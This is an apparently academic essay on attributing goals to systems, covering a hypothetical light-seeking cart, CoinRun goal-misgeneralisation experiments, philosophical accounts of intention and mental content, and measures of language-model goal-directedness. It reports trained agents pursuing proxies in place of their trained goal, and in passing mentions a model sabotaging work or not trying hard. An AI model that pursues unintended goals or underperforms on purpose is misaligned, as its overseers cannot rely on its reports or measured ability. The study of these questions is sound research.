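She has to make sure the cart has had a chance to learn that the heater is warm. It might never come across the heater on its own, so some runs should begin beside it. A cart that hasn't switched to the heater after 20 runs may just be learning slowly. She could estimate how quickly it learns by blocking its usual route and counting the runs it needs to find another. A cart that can't learn at all will always approach the cool lamp. That behavior shows that light guides its steering, but not whether its builder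 chose light as a guide to warmth.

To separate the lamp from its light, she puts the cool lamp in a box that is open on one side, facing a mirror across the room. A low rail keeps the cart out of the area in front of the opening. The cart can now park behind the box, close to the lamp but in the dark, or in front of the mirror, in bright light but metres from the lamp. A cart whose goal was to be near the lamp might go to the mirror at first, because the lamp appears to be there. If it can also recognise the lamp by touch, it should eventually learn to park behind the box. If it keeps choosing the mirror, she can rule out nearness to the lamp as its goal.

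The cart may still want to be in a bright place, or it may just want a high sensor reading. Taping a lit bulb to the sensor gives a high reading everywhere, so a cart that wanted only the reading would have no reason to drive. But the bulb also hides the light the cart steers by, so if the cart stops, she can't tell whether it has what it wants or can't detect where to go. A better test uses a bulb that comes on only when the cart has stood still for a second. The cart can then steer normally, but it gets a high reading wherever it stops. After enough runs, a cart that wants the reading should stop at once, while one that wants to be in a bright place should keep driving to one, provided it has some other way to tell a bright place from the bulb.

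These experiments are also evidence that draining the battery is not the cart's goal, because a cart with only that goal would not need to keep track of the light through all these changes.

### Coins, walls and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments like these on trained programs. One environment was CoinRun, a 2D video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

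Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

An observer who only counted outcomes could easily have missed this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the end and jumped up and down indefinitely while the coin lay to its left.

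The agent might have been heading for the wall, which had always been next to the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. This is evidence against the wall being the goal, at least for the actor, which chooses actions with guidance from the critic. The critic gave the highest values to states in which the agent was touching the wall. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, adding a coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates.

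They also found a case in which an agent pursued a means as if it were the goal. The agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying.

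In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked the way. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not determine whether colour or shape should matter when no object had both.

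These agents may have the wrong goal or a false belief. They didn't learn during the tests, so the reasoning about the cool lamp applies to them. An agent that had learned that coins are always on the right might run right to get the coin. This seems less plausible in CoinRun than for the cart, because the coin is visible on the screen. But Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the coin in one place might not recognise it elsewhere. Their results show what the trained agent will do, but are weaker evidence about what it would do if it could learn.

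Later work in CoinRun examined what happens when an agent sees the coin away from the end of the level while it is still learning. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, and also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later collected coins anywhere. The follow-up in *CoinRun* kept the coin at the end during training but let a different kind of agent continue learning in the test levels, without information about reward. It reports that this agent generalised to the correct goal. Variety therefore helps the agent learn the intended goal for much the same reason that it helps an observer identify one, because neither has a basis for choosing between outcomes that always occur together.

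### Intended or merely foreseen?

Moral philosophers have long needed to distinguish what people intend from what they only foresee. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the agent intends the good effect but not the bad one, either as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. In the standard trolley case, someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. The person pulling the lever foresees the man's death, but the death does nothing to save the five.

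Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this distinction into a definition. Suppose an agent does $a$. To find out what she meant to affect, we look for a set of outcomes $O$ that we could guarantee in advance so that she would no longer have a reason to do $a$. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a'} \; \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\ O \text{ as it would be under } a],$$

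where $u$ is her utility and $a'$ is any alternative action we choose to compare with $a$. She intends to affect the outcomes in $O$ if this condition holds for $O$ but not for any smaller set within it.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Suppose Louis is sure he won't be caught, and that Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would get the 100 without the bomb and have no reason to plant it. He would still have a reason to plant it if only Sibella were certain to die anyway. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

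Now suppose each death is worth 50. If we guarantee only one of them, Louis gets 50 without the bomb and 100 with it, so he still plants it. If we tested one outcome at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither death. The definition also tests outcomes together, so it correctly counts both deaths as intended. It requires the smallest possible set, which excludes Sibella's death in the original case, because guaranteeing both deaths would have stopped Louis but guaranteeing Rufus's was enough.

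The result depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or not worked at all. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

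An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient means to affect whether he lives, but doesn't intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about the best outcome she considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that she may have no influence over that outcome. They imagine a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with a video playing, which it can't cause. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends only that outcome, and not the viewing that its recommendations produce.

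Ward and colleagues solve this by guaranteeing an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent intended to cause it. A spy who sends submarines toward minefields intends them to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when the mines are in the west. If her signal fails and a submarine enters a minefield anyway, she didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever she did.

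They also give a version for observers who don't know the agent's utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its decision rule. If it does, and no smaller change would have been enough, the agent intended the outcome. This version agrees with the utility-based one if the agent always adapts perfectly and switches rules only for a strict gain.

Ward and colleagues apply this test to the CoinRun agents. When someone puts the coin directly in front of the agent trained with a fixed coin, it keeps heading for the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. In the same test, an agent trained with varied coin positions no longer heads for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. The evidence is clearest when the coin is off the agent's route, since touching the coin ended the episode in Langosco and colleagues'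 training levels. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible.

Guaranteeing an outcome can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent wasn't pursuing that outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. A naive reading of their definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, since it stopped once the user no longer needed to learn. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to the text's subject. The experimenters wanted to change only one outcome, but they also changed the information GPT-4 had about the request, much as the bulb on the sensor changed what the cart could detect.

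This test separates side effects from everything the agent brings about for a reason, including means such as the coffee robot's beans. To find out whether the beans are also a goal in themselves, we need a different experiment, such as the one for terminal edges, in which the beans no longer lead to coffee.

### How close can a side effect be?

A variation on the trolley case makes it harder to distinguish a means from a side effect. The side track now loops back to the main track, and the trolley will stop before it reaches the five people only if it hits the man on the loop. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible here than in the standard case. But someone who pulls it could say that she intended only for the trolley to hit the man, and that his death was an unfortunate side effect, since the collision would stop the trolley even if he survived.

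Some effects seem so closely tied to what an agent intends that she can't plausibly claim not to have intended them, but it is hard to say how close the tie has to be. Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that, under their definition, what an agent intends depends heavily on the variables used to model the situation. For example, an agent might stop a trolley by making it hit a man. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting him and for his death, the agent intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend to kill him. If the model has a single variable for his death, and this is what stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable if the agent can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

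The choice of variables can also hide a goal. In another of their examples, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades, which are worth 10 to her and will get her a job worth another 10. By their definition, she intends to get the grades but not the job. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because they would still get her the job, so the smallest set leaves the job out. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from the grades changes the result. Guaranteeing that feeling and the job would now also be enough to stop her studying, so she intends both the grades and the job.

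Closeness seems less of a problem for identifying a goal than for assigning blame. We can imagine giving the man armour that lets him survive the collision and stop the trolley just as effectively. If the agent would still pull the lever, his death wasn't her goal, and knowing this helps us predict what she will do. Whether she may use this as an excuse is a separate moral question. But we can make this prediction only if we can separate the collision from the death, at least in imagination.

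### Outcomes that nobody can separate

Sometimes we can't tell a goal from a side effect. Suppose a cart in a sealed corridor 10 metres long always drives to the left-hand end. It may be trying to get close to the left wall or far from the right wall. The two distances always add up to 10, so each is a one-to-one function of the other, and MEG gives them the same score. The terminal-edge test requires the experimenter to change one distance without changing the other, which she can't do unless she can move a wall. Kenton and colleagues advise against including such variables in the same model, saying that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another.

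Langosco and colleagues describe a distinction due to Amin and Singh. Two utility functions may differ in a way that never affects a choice, as when one is double the other. Or they may differ in a way that would lead to different choices in some situation the observer hasn't seen. The corridor is an example of the second kind, even if nobody will ever be able to move the walls.

On one view, the cart is after whichever distance it would pursue if someone moved a wall and the cart could learn about it. This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which depends on how a system would adapt, whether or not anyone can run the experiment. But the system may not have had a single goal before the change. In CoinRun, the coin, the wall and the far right were always together in training. When they were separated, the actor went right while the critic gave the highest value to the wall,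 and the coin seemed to influence neither. Similarly, someone who loves visiting a village where all her friends live may not know whether she goes for the village or the friends. If the friends move away, her next choice might settle which one she goes for, rather than reveal a preference she already had.

Someone who follows Dennett and attributes goals because they help with prediction could say there is nothing more to discover. Both goals predict the agent's behavior equally well in the sealed corridor, so there would be no reason to call one of them the real one. The difference would matter to an observer who expected someone to open the corridor next year, but only because it would then affect her predictions.

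Those who think that an internal representation fixes a system's goal can look inside the system. If the cart has a range finder that points only at the right wall, and its motor runs until the measured distance stops growing, this is good evidence that it is trying to get away from that wall. Looking inside may also reveal that the cart doesn't measure its distance to either wall and simply runs its motor for ten seconds. MacDermott and colleagues accept that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is pursuing, though they describe this research as still at an early stage.

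Even this doesn't help when the two outcomes are the same by definition. "The cart is within a metre of the lamp" and "the lamp is within a metre of the cart" are true in exactly the same states, so moving walls or lamps could never make one true without the other. A person can have different attitudes to the same outcome under two descriptions. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't want to run over the pedestrian, and telling him that the pedestrian was his uncle might have changed how he steered. There is nothing comparable to tell the cart, so the two descriptions seem to be of a single goal.

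## Can the goal be stated without the analyst's own concepts?

An observer who says that the cart is within a metre of the lamp relies on her own concepts, and swapping "cart" and "lamp" in the sentence doesn't change that. She has decided to treat the lamp as one object, to measure its distance from the cart, and to count 10 centimetres and 90 centimetres as the same outcome.

She makes at least six kinds of choice before she can state the cart's goal:

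| What she chooses | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the system | The cart alone | The cart and the person who recharges it |
| Variables | Position and light | Position, light and temperature |
| Coarse-graining | "At the lamp" means within a metre | "At the lamp" means within a centimetre |
| Weighting of states | Equal areas of floor count equally | Equal distances from the lamp count equally |
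| Perturbations | Shoves and boxes | Reversed steering |
| Candidate utilities | Light or warmth | Light, warmth or distance from the walls |

Any of these choices can change the result. For example, the cart recovers from shoves but not from reversed steering, so whether it looks robust depends on which perturbation she tries. Orseau and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by assuming somebody has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

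### The same runs, different numbers

When the cart always stopped in one of the same 10 squares out of 1,000 equally weighted ones, it narrowed the possibilities by about 6.6 bits. If the observer instead sorts the squares into two equally weighted classes, "there" and "not there", the same behavior narrows the possibilities by only 1 bit, because it rules out one of two equal possibilities.

The drop comes from the weights, not from the grouping. If $\mu(T)$ is the share of the total weight that falls on the target set, the narrowing is

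$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(T)}.$$

With two classes, the narrowing is still 6.6 bits if "there" keeps its original weight of 1/100. It falls to 1 bit because she raised that weight to 1/2. She could also increase the narrowing by cutting each of the 990 squares outside the target set into 100 pieces and giving every piece and every uncut square equal weight. The target set would then be 10 out of 99,010, and the narrowing would be 13.3 bits. If she cut all 1,000 squares in the same way, it would stay at 6.6 bits.

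She may find it natural to weight a floor by area, but weighting it by distance from the lamp isn't a mistake either, and the two can give different results. In a round room with a radius of 10 metres and the lamp at its centre, a cart might always stop within 1 metre of the lamp. That region is 1/100 of the area, which gives 6.6 bits, but 1/10 of the range of distances, which gives 3.3 bits. She could instead get the weight from an experiment by running a cart that drives at random. If it stops at the lamp once in 50 runs, always stopping there gives about 5.6 bits, though she still has to decide how the random cart drives.

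Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If two carts have the same basin and one cart's target set lies inside the other's, the cart with the smaller set narrows the possibilities at least as much under every weighting. So the analyst can sometimes tell which of two carts is more selective without measuring how selective either one is.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness has a similar weakness. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score may change if an analyst replaces a many-valued variable with a binary one. Suppose a cart always takes the single best of eight headings. Its score is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ if the analyst records the heading, but $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if she records only whether the cart went toward or away from the lamp.

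### A goal for every behaviour

If more detailed descriptions give higher scores, an analyst might be tempted to use the most detailed description available. That would bring back the trivial goal that fits any behaviour. Let $\pi$ be any deterministic decision rule, so that $\pi(x)$ is what the system does when it observes $x$, and define

$$U(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = \pi(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

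If the goal is defined as making the moves the system made, each of its actions is the only best one. The triangle that ran in circles, for example, would get the maximum score, but we would learn nothing from this goal that we didn't already know from the moves.

There is also a trivial goal at the other extreme. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall the classical result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. They also suggest that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

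MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by letting the analyst define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. This works only if those variables are coarse enough. If she records the triangle's square at every step across open floor, she can work out every move. A utility function that rewards only this path then restores the trivial goal, even though it is not defined over moves. If she records only where the triangle finishes, many paths count as the same outcome, so the triangle's repeatedly reaching that outcome is informative.

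No two runs of a real cart are alike in every detail, so equifinality depends on some coarse-graining. The observer has to group outcomes into classes, but she may be able to find good reasons for choosing one set of classes over another.

### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there are such reasons in general. They start from the fact that a goal can always be more or less specific. A tennis player may be trying to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. If a list of statements $p_1, \dots, p_n$ describes one goal, adding $p_{n+1}$ describes a narrower one, and they ask how anyone could tell which of the two a system is pursuing. They also consider replacing a statement with a similar one, or with one that it implies. If a mouse's goal is to obtain cheese, would it achieve that goal by getting cream cheese, or by acquiring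 the legal rights to the cheese?

In the case of the mouse, experiments can separate the three goals they start with:

| Test | It wants this piece | It wants any cheese | It wants to end its hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cheese for another piece | Loses interest | Still comes | Still comes |
| Offer bread instead | Ignores it | Ignores it | Comes |
| Feed it bread beforehand | Still comes | Still comes | Loses interest |

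The predictions assume that the mouse can tell the foods apart and has had time to learn how each affects it. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that each test leaves other qualifications untested. A mouse that comes for every cheese used in these trials may still refuse buffalo cheese, or cheese in a different grid. No series of tests will cover every qualification someone might add.

That is true, but it also applies to properties that nobody considers subjective. Chemists say that sugar dissolves in water, though they haven't tested every lump. They may be wrong about some untested condition, as with any generalisation. The unlimited supply of narrower hypotheses means that our knowledge of a goal is always incomplete, but there can still be a fact about what the goal is.

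Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different goal attributions may each predict well in their own context. They conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, and so can't objectively measure the system's goal-directedness. The score does describe a relation, but a relation can be a matter of fact. For example, how well a key fits a lock depends on both objects, but not on anyone's preferences.

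They also say the measures aren't fundamentally misguided. They ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and use the measures only in appropriate settings. Someone who thinks goals are objective could accept both requests.

### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues claim more broadly that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*. A frame consists of four commitments: where the system's boundary is, which variables describe the causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

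Their examples show how each commitment can matter. The boundary of someone feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on the activity. The boundary of a program that learns with a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers, and that choice can change which decision rule is optimal. If a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could call falling over the wall's action, though it seems better to attribute the action to the ball and its operator. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. That explains the disagreement over frozen policies, because a frozen policy that reads a sign changes its action without changing its rule.

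They repeatedly call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that the answer is relative to them. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame, but it has only one value in each, and physicists have a rule for converting one value into the other.

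Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They say they offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Until someone supplies both, we can't say in general which conclusions are the same in every frame. But where the cart stops after a particular shove doesn't depend on whether the observer labels that place "at the lamp", and the comparison of nested target sets holds for every weighting.

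They also leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. If it can, the choice isn't arbitrary, because some frames predict or explain better than others. Some frames also seem to disagree only because they answer different questions. An observer who studies the cart and one who studies the cart together with its builder can report different goals without contradicting each other.

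### Patterns that nobody has noticed

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that patterns can be objective even though observers choose which ones to use. He prints six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with different amounts of random noise. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing.

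Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses or interests might easily see existing patterns that we miss.

To apply this test to the cart, suppose an observer starts it once from each of the 1,000 squares in its basin and records where it stops. Naming one square out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the full record takes about 10,000. If she first lists the ten squares of the target set, which takes about 100 bits, she then needs 3.3 bits per run to identify the stopping square. The total falls to about 3,400 bits.

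The analyst can try other classes, but she can't make them work equally well. A list of ten squares where the cart never stops would save no bits. "The ten squares by the lamp or anywhere in the far half of the room" is true of every run, but it covers 510 squares and saves only about 1 bit per run, so the record would still take about 9,000 bits.

The analyst can't create a pattern by inventing a name for it. Dennett considers someone who labels six 900-bit pictures A to F and transmits only the letter. This looks far shorter, but a general system would need a name for every possible picture, and those names would take as many bits as the pictures themselves.

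This answers the claim that any grouping is as good as any other, but it doesn't guarantee a single best one. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown bets on a more complicated one and expects few, and both can get rich. For the cart, Jones might predict that it always goes to the lamp, and Brown that it goes to the lamp unless the floor is wet. Brown is right more often, but he has to check the floor. Dennett also thinks that two interpretations of a person could be equally reliable in the long run and yet disagree about a crucial decision, with no deeper fact to settle which was correct, so the choice between them would be up to the observer.

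That leaves some role for the interpreter's purposes, which may seem to make the account circular, since her purposes are goals too. If every goal depended on an interpreter's goals, we would need another interpreter for hers, and so on. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, has a related doubt about views on which a thought's content depends on our interests in describing it. She isn't convinced that they are an alternative to saying that content is non-physical, that it doesn't exist, or that science can explain it. Dennett's criterion avoids the regress, at least for the existence of a pattern, because a shorter description can exist without an interpreter, though choosing between real patterns still requires one.

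### Letting the system do the grouping

An analyst could reduce her role further by grouping outcomes according to how the system treats them. The simplest way is to list the states where the system stops. For the cart, the target set is then a list of ten numbered squares, which she can write without the concept of a lamp or of being near one. But she still chose to divide the floor into squares, and she can't apply the list in another room.

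A more useful method is to swap outcomes and see whether the system responds. Let $o$ and $o'$ be two objects, such as a bulb and an LED, and let $C$ be a set of situations in which she can put either one. She groups them together if

$$P(b \mid c, o) = P(b \mid c, o')$$

for every behaviour $b$ and every situation $c$ in $C$. If the swap never changes what the cart does, she has no behavioural reason to distinguish the two objects. The cart might put a bulb and an LED in one class although a shop sells them in different aisles.

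In practice, the analyst can't require the cart to behave identically toward all the bulbs in a class. It may drive slightly faster toward a brighter bulb, which would put every bulb in a class of its own. If she ignores small differences, she still can't tell from the similarity of neighbouring bulbs where a class ends. The cart may treat a 100-watt bulb like a 95-watt one, a 95-watt bulb like a 90-watt one, and so on, but treat a 100-watt bulb very differently from a 20-watt one. She could record only whether the cart stops beside the bulb, but then she is choosing what counts as the same behaviour.

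The analyst also has to decide how long to leave each swap in place. A mouse may run to wax cheese as eagerly as to real cheese until it has bitten into the wax a few times, so the two may belong to the same class on the first trial but not by the tenth.

Computer scientists and physicists use related methods to simplify models. One is *bisimulation*, which treats two states as equivalent if they have the same immediate results and each available action leads, with the same probabilities, to equivalent states. Imagine a cart in a long corridor with a lamp in the middle, where the only result that matters is reaching the lamp. If the cart's actions are "toward the lamp" and "away from it", being 3 metres to the left of the lamp is equivalent to being 3 metres to the right. If its actions are "left" and "right", the two positions aren't equivalent, because going left takes the cart away from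 the lamp in one and toward it in the other. So which states count as equivalent depends on how the modeller describes the actions.

*Causal states* instead group histories that give the same probabilities for everything that happens next. Suppose a cart alternates between lamps A and B. To predict where it goes next, an observer needs to know only which lamp it visited last, so there are two causal states. If she had recorded only "at a lamp", every observation would be the same and there would be only one causal state. In both methods, the observer must first choose what to record, and the classes then follow from the system's behaviour.

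### A class without a name

Suppose a cart approaches a light bulb, an LED, a candle and the reflection of a bulb in a mirror, but ignores a red lamp. English has no everyday word for just the things the cart approaches. "Lights" would include the red lamp, and "lamps" would leave out the candle. An analyst can still state her finding by listing the four objects the cart approaches and the one it ignores.

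The list is accurate, and it doesn't force the cart's behaviour into a category that suits people. But she can't tell from it whether the cart would approach a firefly, a television or a blue LED. If ten objects remain untested, each could belong to the class or not, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ classes are consistent with her observations.

To predict what the cart will do next, she needs a hypothesis about what the listed objects have in common. The cart might approach anything that gives off whitish light. It might have a filter that blocks long wavelengths, so that it responds to anything that sends its sensor enough light at wavelengths below about 600 nanometres. Or the red lamp may have been too dim. A blue LED would help separate the first two hypotheses, and a much brighter red lamp would test the third. After each test, the class of objects she reports depends less on the categories she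 found natural at the start.

The analyst could try to avoid hypotheses by defining the class as "whatever this cart would approach". That definition is correct for every untested object, but she can't use it to make predictions, because she can only find out whether an object belongs to the class by showing it to the cart. Dennett's test doesn't settle untested cases either. A list of the four objects shortens the record of past runs, but two rules that shorten it equally well can give different predictions for the firefly.

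Her concepts therefore matter most when she generalizes beyond the runs she has seen, and new runs can correct them. If she predicts that the cart will ignore the blue LED but the cart drives straight to it, she has to change the class.

### What does the frog snap at?

Philosophers have long argued about a similar case. A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies, but it will also snap at a small lead pellet tossed past it. In a pond, nearly every small, dark, moving thing is a fly, and flies are food. So we could say the frog is after flies, after food, or after small, dark, moving things.

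The argument is about *content*, meaning what a state in the frog's brain represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which content depends on biological function, usually what natural selection favoured a mechanism for doing. These theories differ on what the frog's brain state represents.

In Ruth Millikan's version, what a signal represents depends on whatever uses it. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. The frog's snap helps it survive when food is in front of it, so on this view the signal represents food. *How Frogs See the World* objects that this leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving. It proposes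 choosing between theories by asking which content fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour.

Neander starts from what the signal responds to. According to Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, her main case is a group of cells in a toad's midbrain that worms reliably activate. She thinks the cells represent a small elongated object moving along its longest axis. Others say they represent a worm, or an edible snack. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that the consensus seems to be that none of the many attempted solutions is convincing. Withrington (2024) has since proposed another version of the theory in *Frogs recognize prey*.

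If we group together the outcomes a frog treats alike, "small dark moving things" describes its goal better than "food" does, at least if the frog never learns. It responds to a pellet as it does to a fly, but might respond differently to a fly that isn't moving. If the frog stopped going after pellets once it had swallowed several, "food" would become the better description.

A thought experiment by Peter Schulte, which Garson retells, shows why the dispute persists. Some insects turn red whenever they eat potassium. Toads snap only at the red ones, and they evolved to do so because they need potassium. A toad would also snap at a potassium-free insect that had been painted red, so its behaviour converges on red insects. An insect's colour therefore predicts whether a toad will snap at it, but the need for potassium explains why toads have this habit.

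The choice also determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that swallows a pellet has made an error if its goal is food, but not if its goal is small dark moving things. Many philosophers think that nothing is a genuine representation unless it could be wrong. A claim about convergence is only about what the frog will snap at, so it doesn't include any standard of error.

### The fly or its image

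It can also be unclear whether the target is an object or the sensory input the object produces. A frog detects a fly only through an image on its retina, so perhaps it is responding to fly-shaped images and not to flies. Similarly, the cart could be steering toward the lamp or toward a pattern of light at its sensor. It approaches a reflection, which suggests that the lamp itself isn't essential.

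Garson defends an answer by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Dretske concedes that if an animal has only one way to detect something, as a worm with light-sensitive cells under its skin does, nothing in principle settles whether its internal state is about that thing or the cue. But a kangaroo rat may detect rattlesnakes both by sight and by sound. Either cue produces the same internal state, so it would be odd to say that the state is about one of the cues rather than the snake, which they have in common.

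Dretske argues against saying that the state is about "this image or that sound", because some animals learn new cues. If the rat also learns to recognise snakes by smell, the list of cues grows while the thing they indicate is still a snake, so any fixed list of cues would eventually be wrong.

Schulte deals with such lists differently, by requiring the content to be the most natural cause of the state, meaning the least disjunctive one (the one whose description relies least on "or"). Garson objects that this requirement is ad hoc. It also brings back the analyst's concepts, because what looks like a list in one vocabulary may be a single thing in another. For example, "bulb or LED or candle or reflection" could be replaced by "a source of light with a wavelength below 600 nanometres".

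Dretske's answer is easier to test from outside. An experimenter could pair the lamp with a hum, then cover its light and see whether the cart follows the hum. If the cart learned to use several cues like this, she would have good reason to say the lamp was its goal. But these experiments wouldn't show which description of the lamp mattered, just as Dretske's argument doesn't settle whether the rat's state is about rattlesnakes or danger.

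### Describing a target without crediting the system with concepts

Any description of a system's target uses concepts, but the system doesn't need to have them. A cart can steer toward a lamp that was a wedding present without having the concept of a wedding present. Similarly, a person has to understand wavelengths to say that the cart approaches sources of short-wavelength light, but the cart needs only a sensor and a filter to do it.

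Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They use this example to argue that a goal isn't always fully encoded inside the agent. The observer's word "cheese" correctly describes where the mouse's searches have ended so far, but "something yellow" may better predict what the mouse will do when the observer puts a yellow block of wax in the grid. The observer can compare the two predictions without deciding whether the mouse has a concept of cheese or of yellow.

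An intermediate possibility, which some philosophers accept, is that an animal can represent its surroundings without having the concepts we would use to say what it represents. They call this *nonconceptual content*, an idea that *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* traces to Gareth Evans's remarks about perceptual experience. A frog might represent a fly's position and movement in this sense without having the concept of an insect. Even this claim requires showing that the frog represents something, which a claim about its target set does not.

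For a simple system, we may not need a word for the class. An engineer could fit a light meter with a copy of the cart's filter and mark the reading at which the cart starts to drive. Anyone could then point the meter at a firefly or a television and predict whether the cart would approach it. But the engineer would first have to work out that the filter was the part to copy.

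## What happens when these tests are applied to language-model agents?

An engineer can copy the cart's filter because a single part determines which lights the cart approaches. A language model has no part that is as easy to copy. It is a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to a game or a computer, so that some of its text counts as an action and it can read the result before acting again. This is only one use of the word, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that AI researchers have no widely accepted definition of "agent".

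### A goal in the prompt

When a system's output is text, an observer has to decide which of many differently worded answers count as the same outcome. She doesn't have this problem when the outcome is a cart's distance from a lamp, which she can measure.

She also has a candidate goal from the start, because the *prompt*, the text a user gives the model, usually states one. But the model may pursue that goal only weakly, or training may have given it other tendencies. If she tests only the stated goal, she learns how well it explains the behaviour, but not what else might explain it.

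She could try to avoid the prompt by looking for the goal in the model's own text, but some goal will always fit that perfectly. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes $y$ after the prompt $x$, and suppose she takes its utility function to be $U(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x)$. The most random decision rules for this utility function, which maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) uses for its predictions, are proportional to

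$$e^{\beta U(x,y)} = p(y \mid x)^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the model itself. Suppose the model chooses among 50,000 tokens and is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 8. Its score is $\log 50{,}000 - \log 8 \approx 8.7$ per token, whether it is helping the user or sabotaging the work.

Researchers therefore give models tasks in which success depends on something other than the wording, such as finding a way across a grid. Lassiter and Bent list a navigation measure that gives a failed run 0 and otherwise divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken. Orseau and colleagues' triangle, which took 66 steps when the shortest path was 36, would score 0.55. But an agent could get this score because it was bad at finding its way or because it wasn't trying very hard.

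### Measuring what a model can do first

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates these two explanations by estimating a model's capabilities first, then asking how fully it uses them. If $R$ is the model's average performance, $R_0$ is the performance of random choices, and $R^*$ is the best performance that its capabilities allow, its goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}.$$

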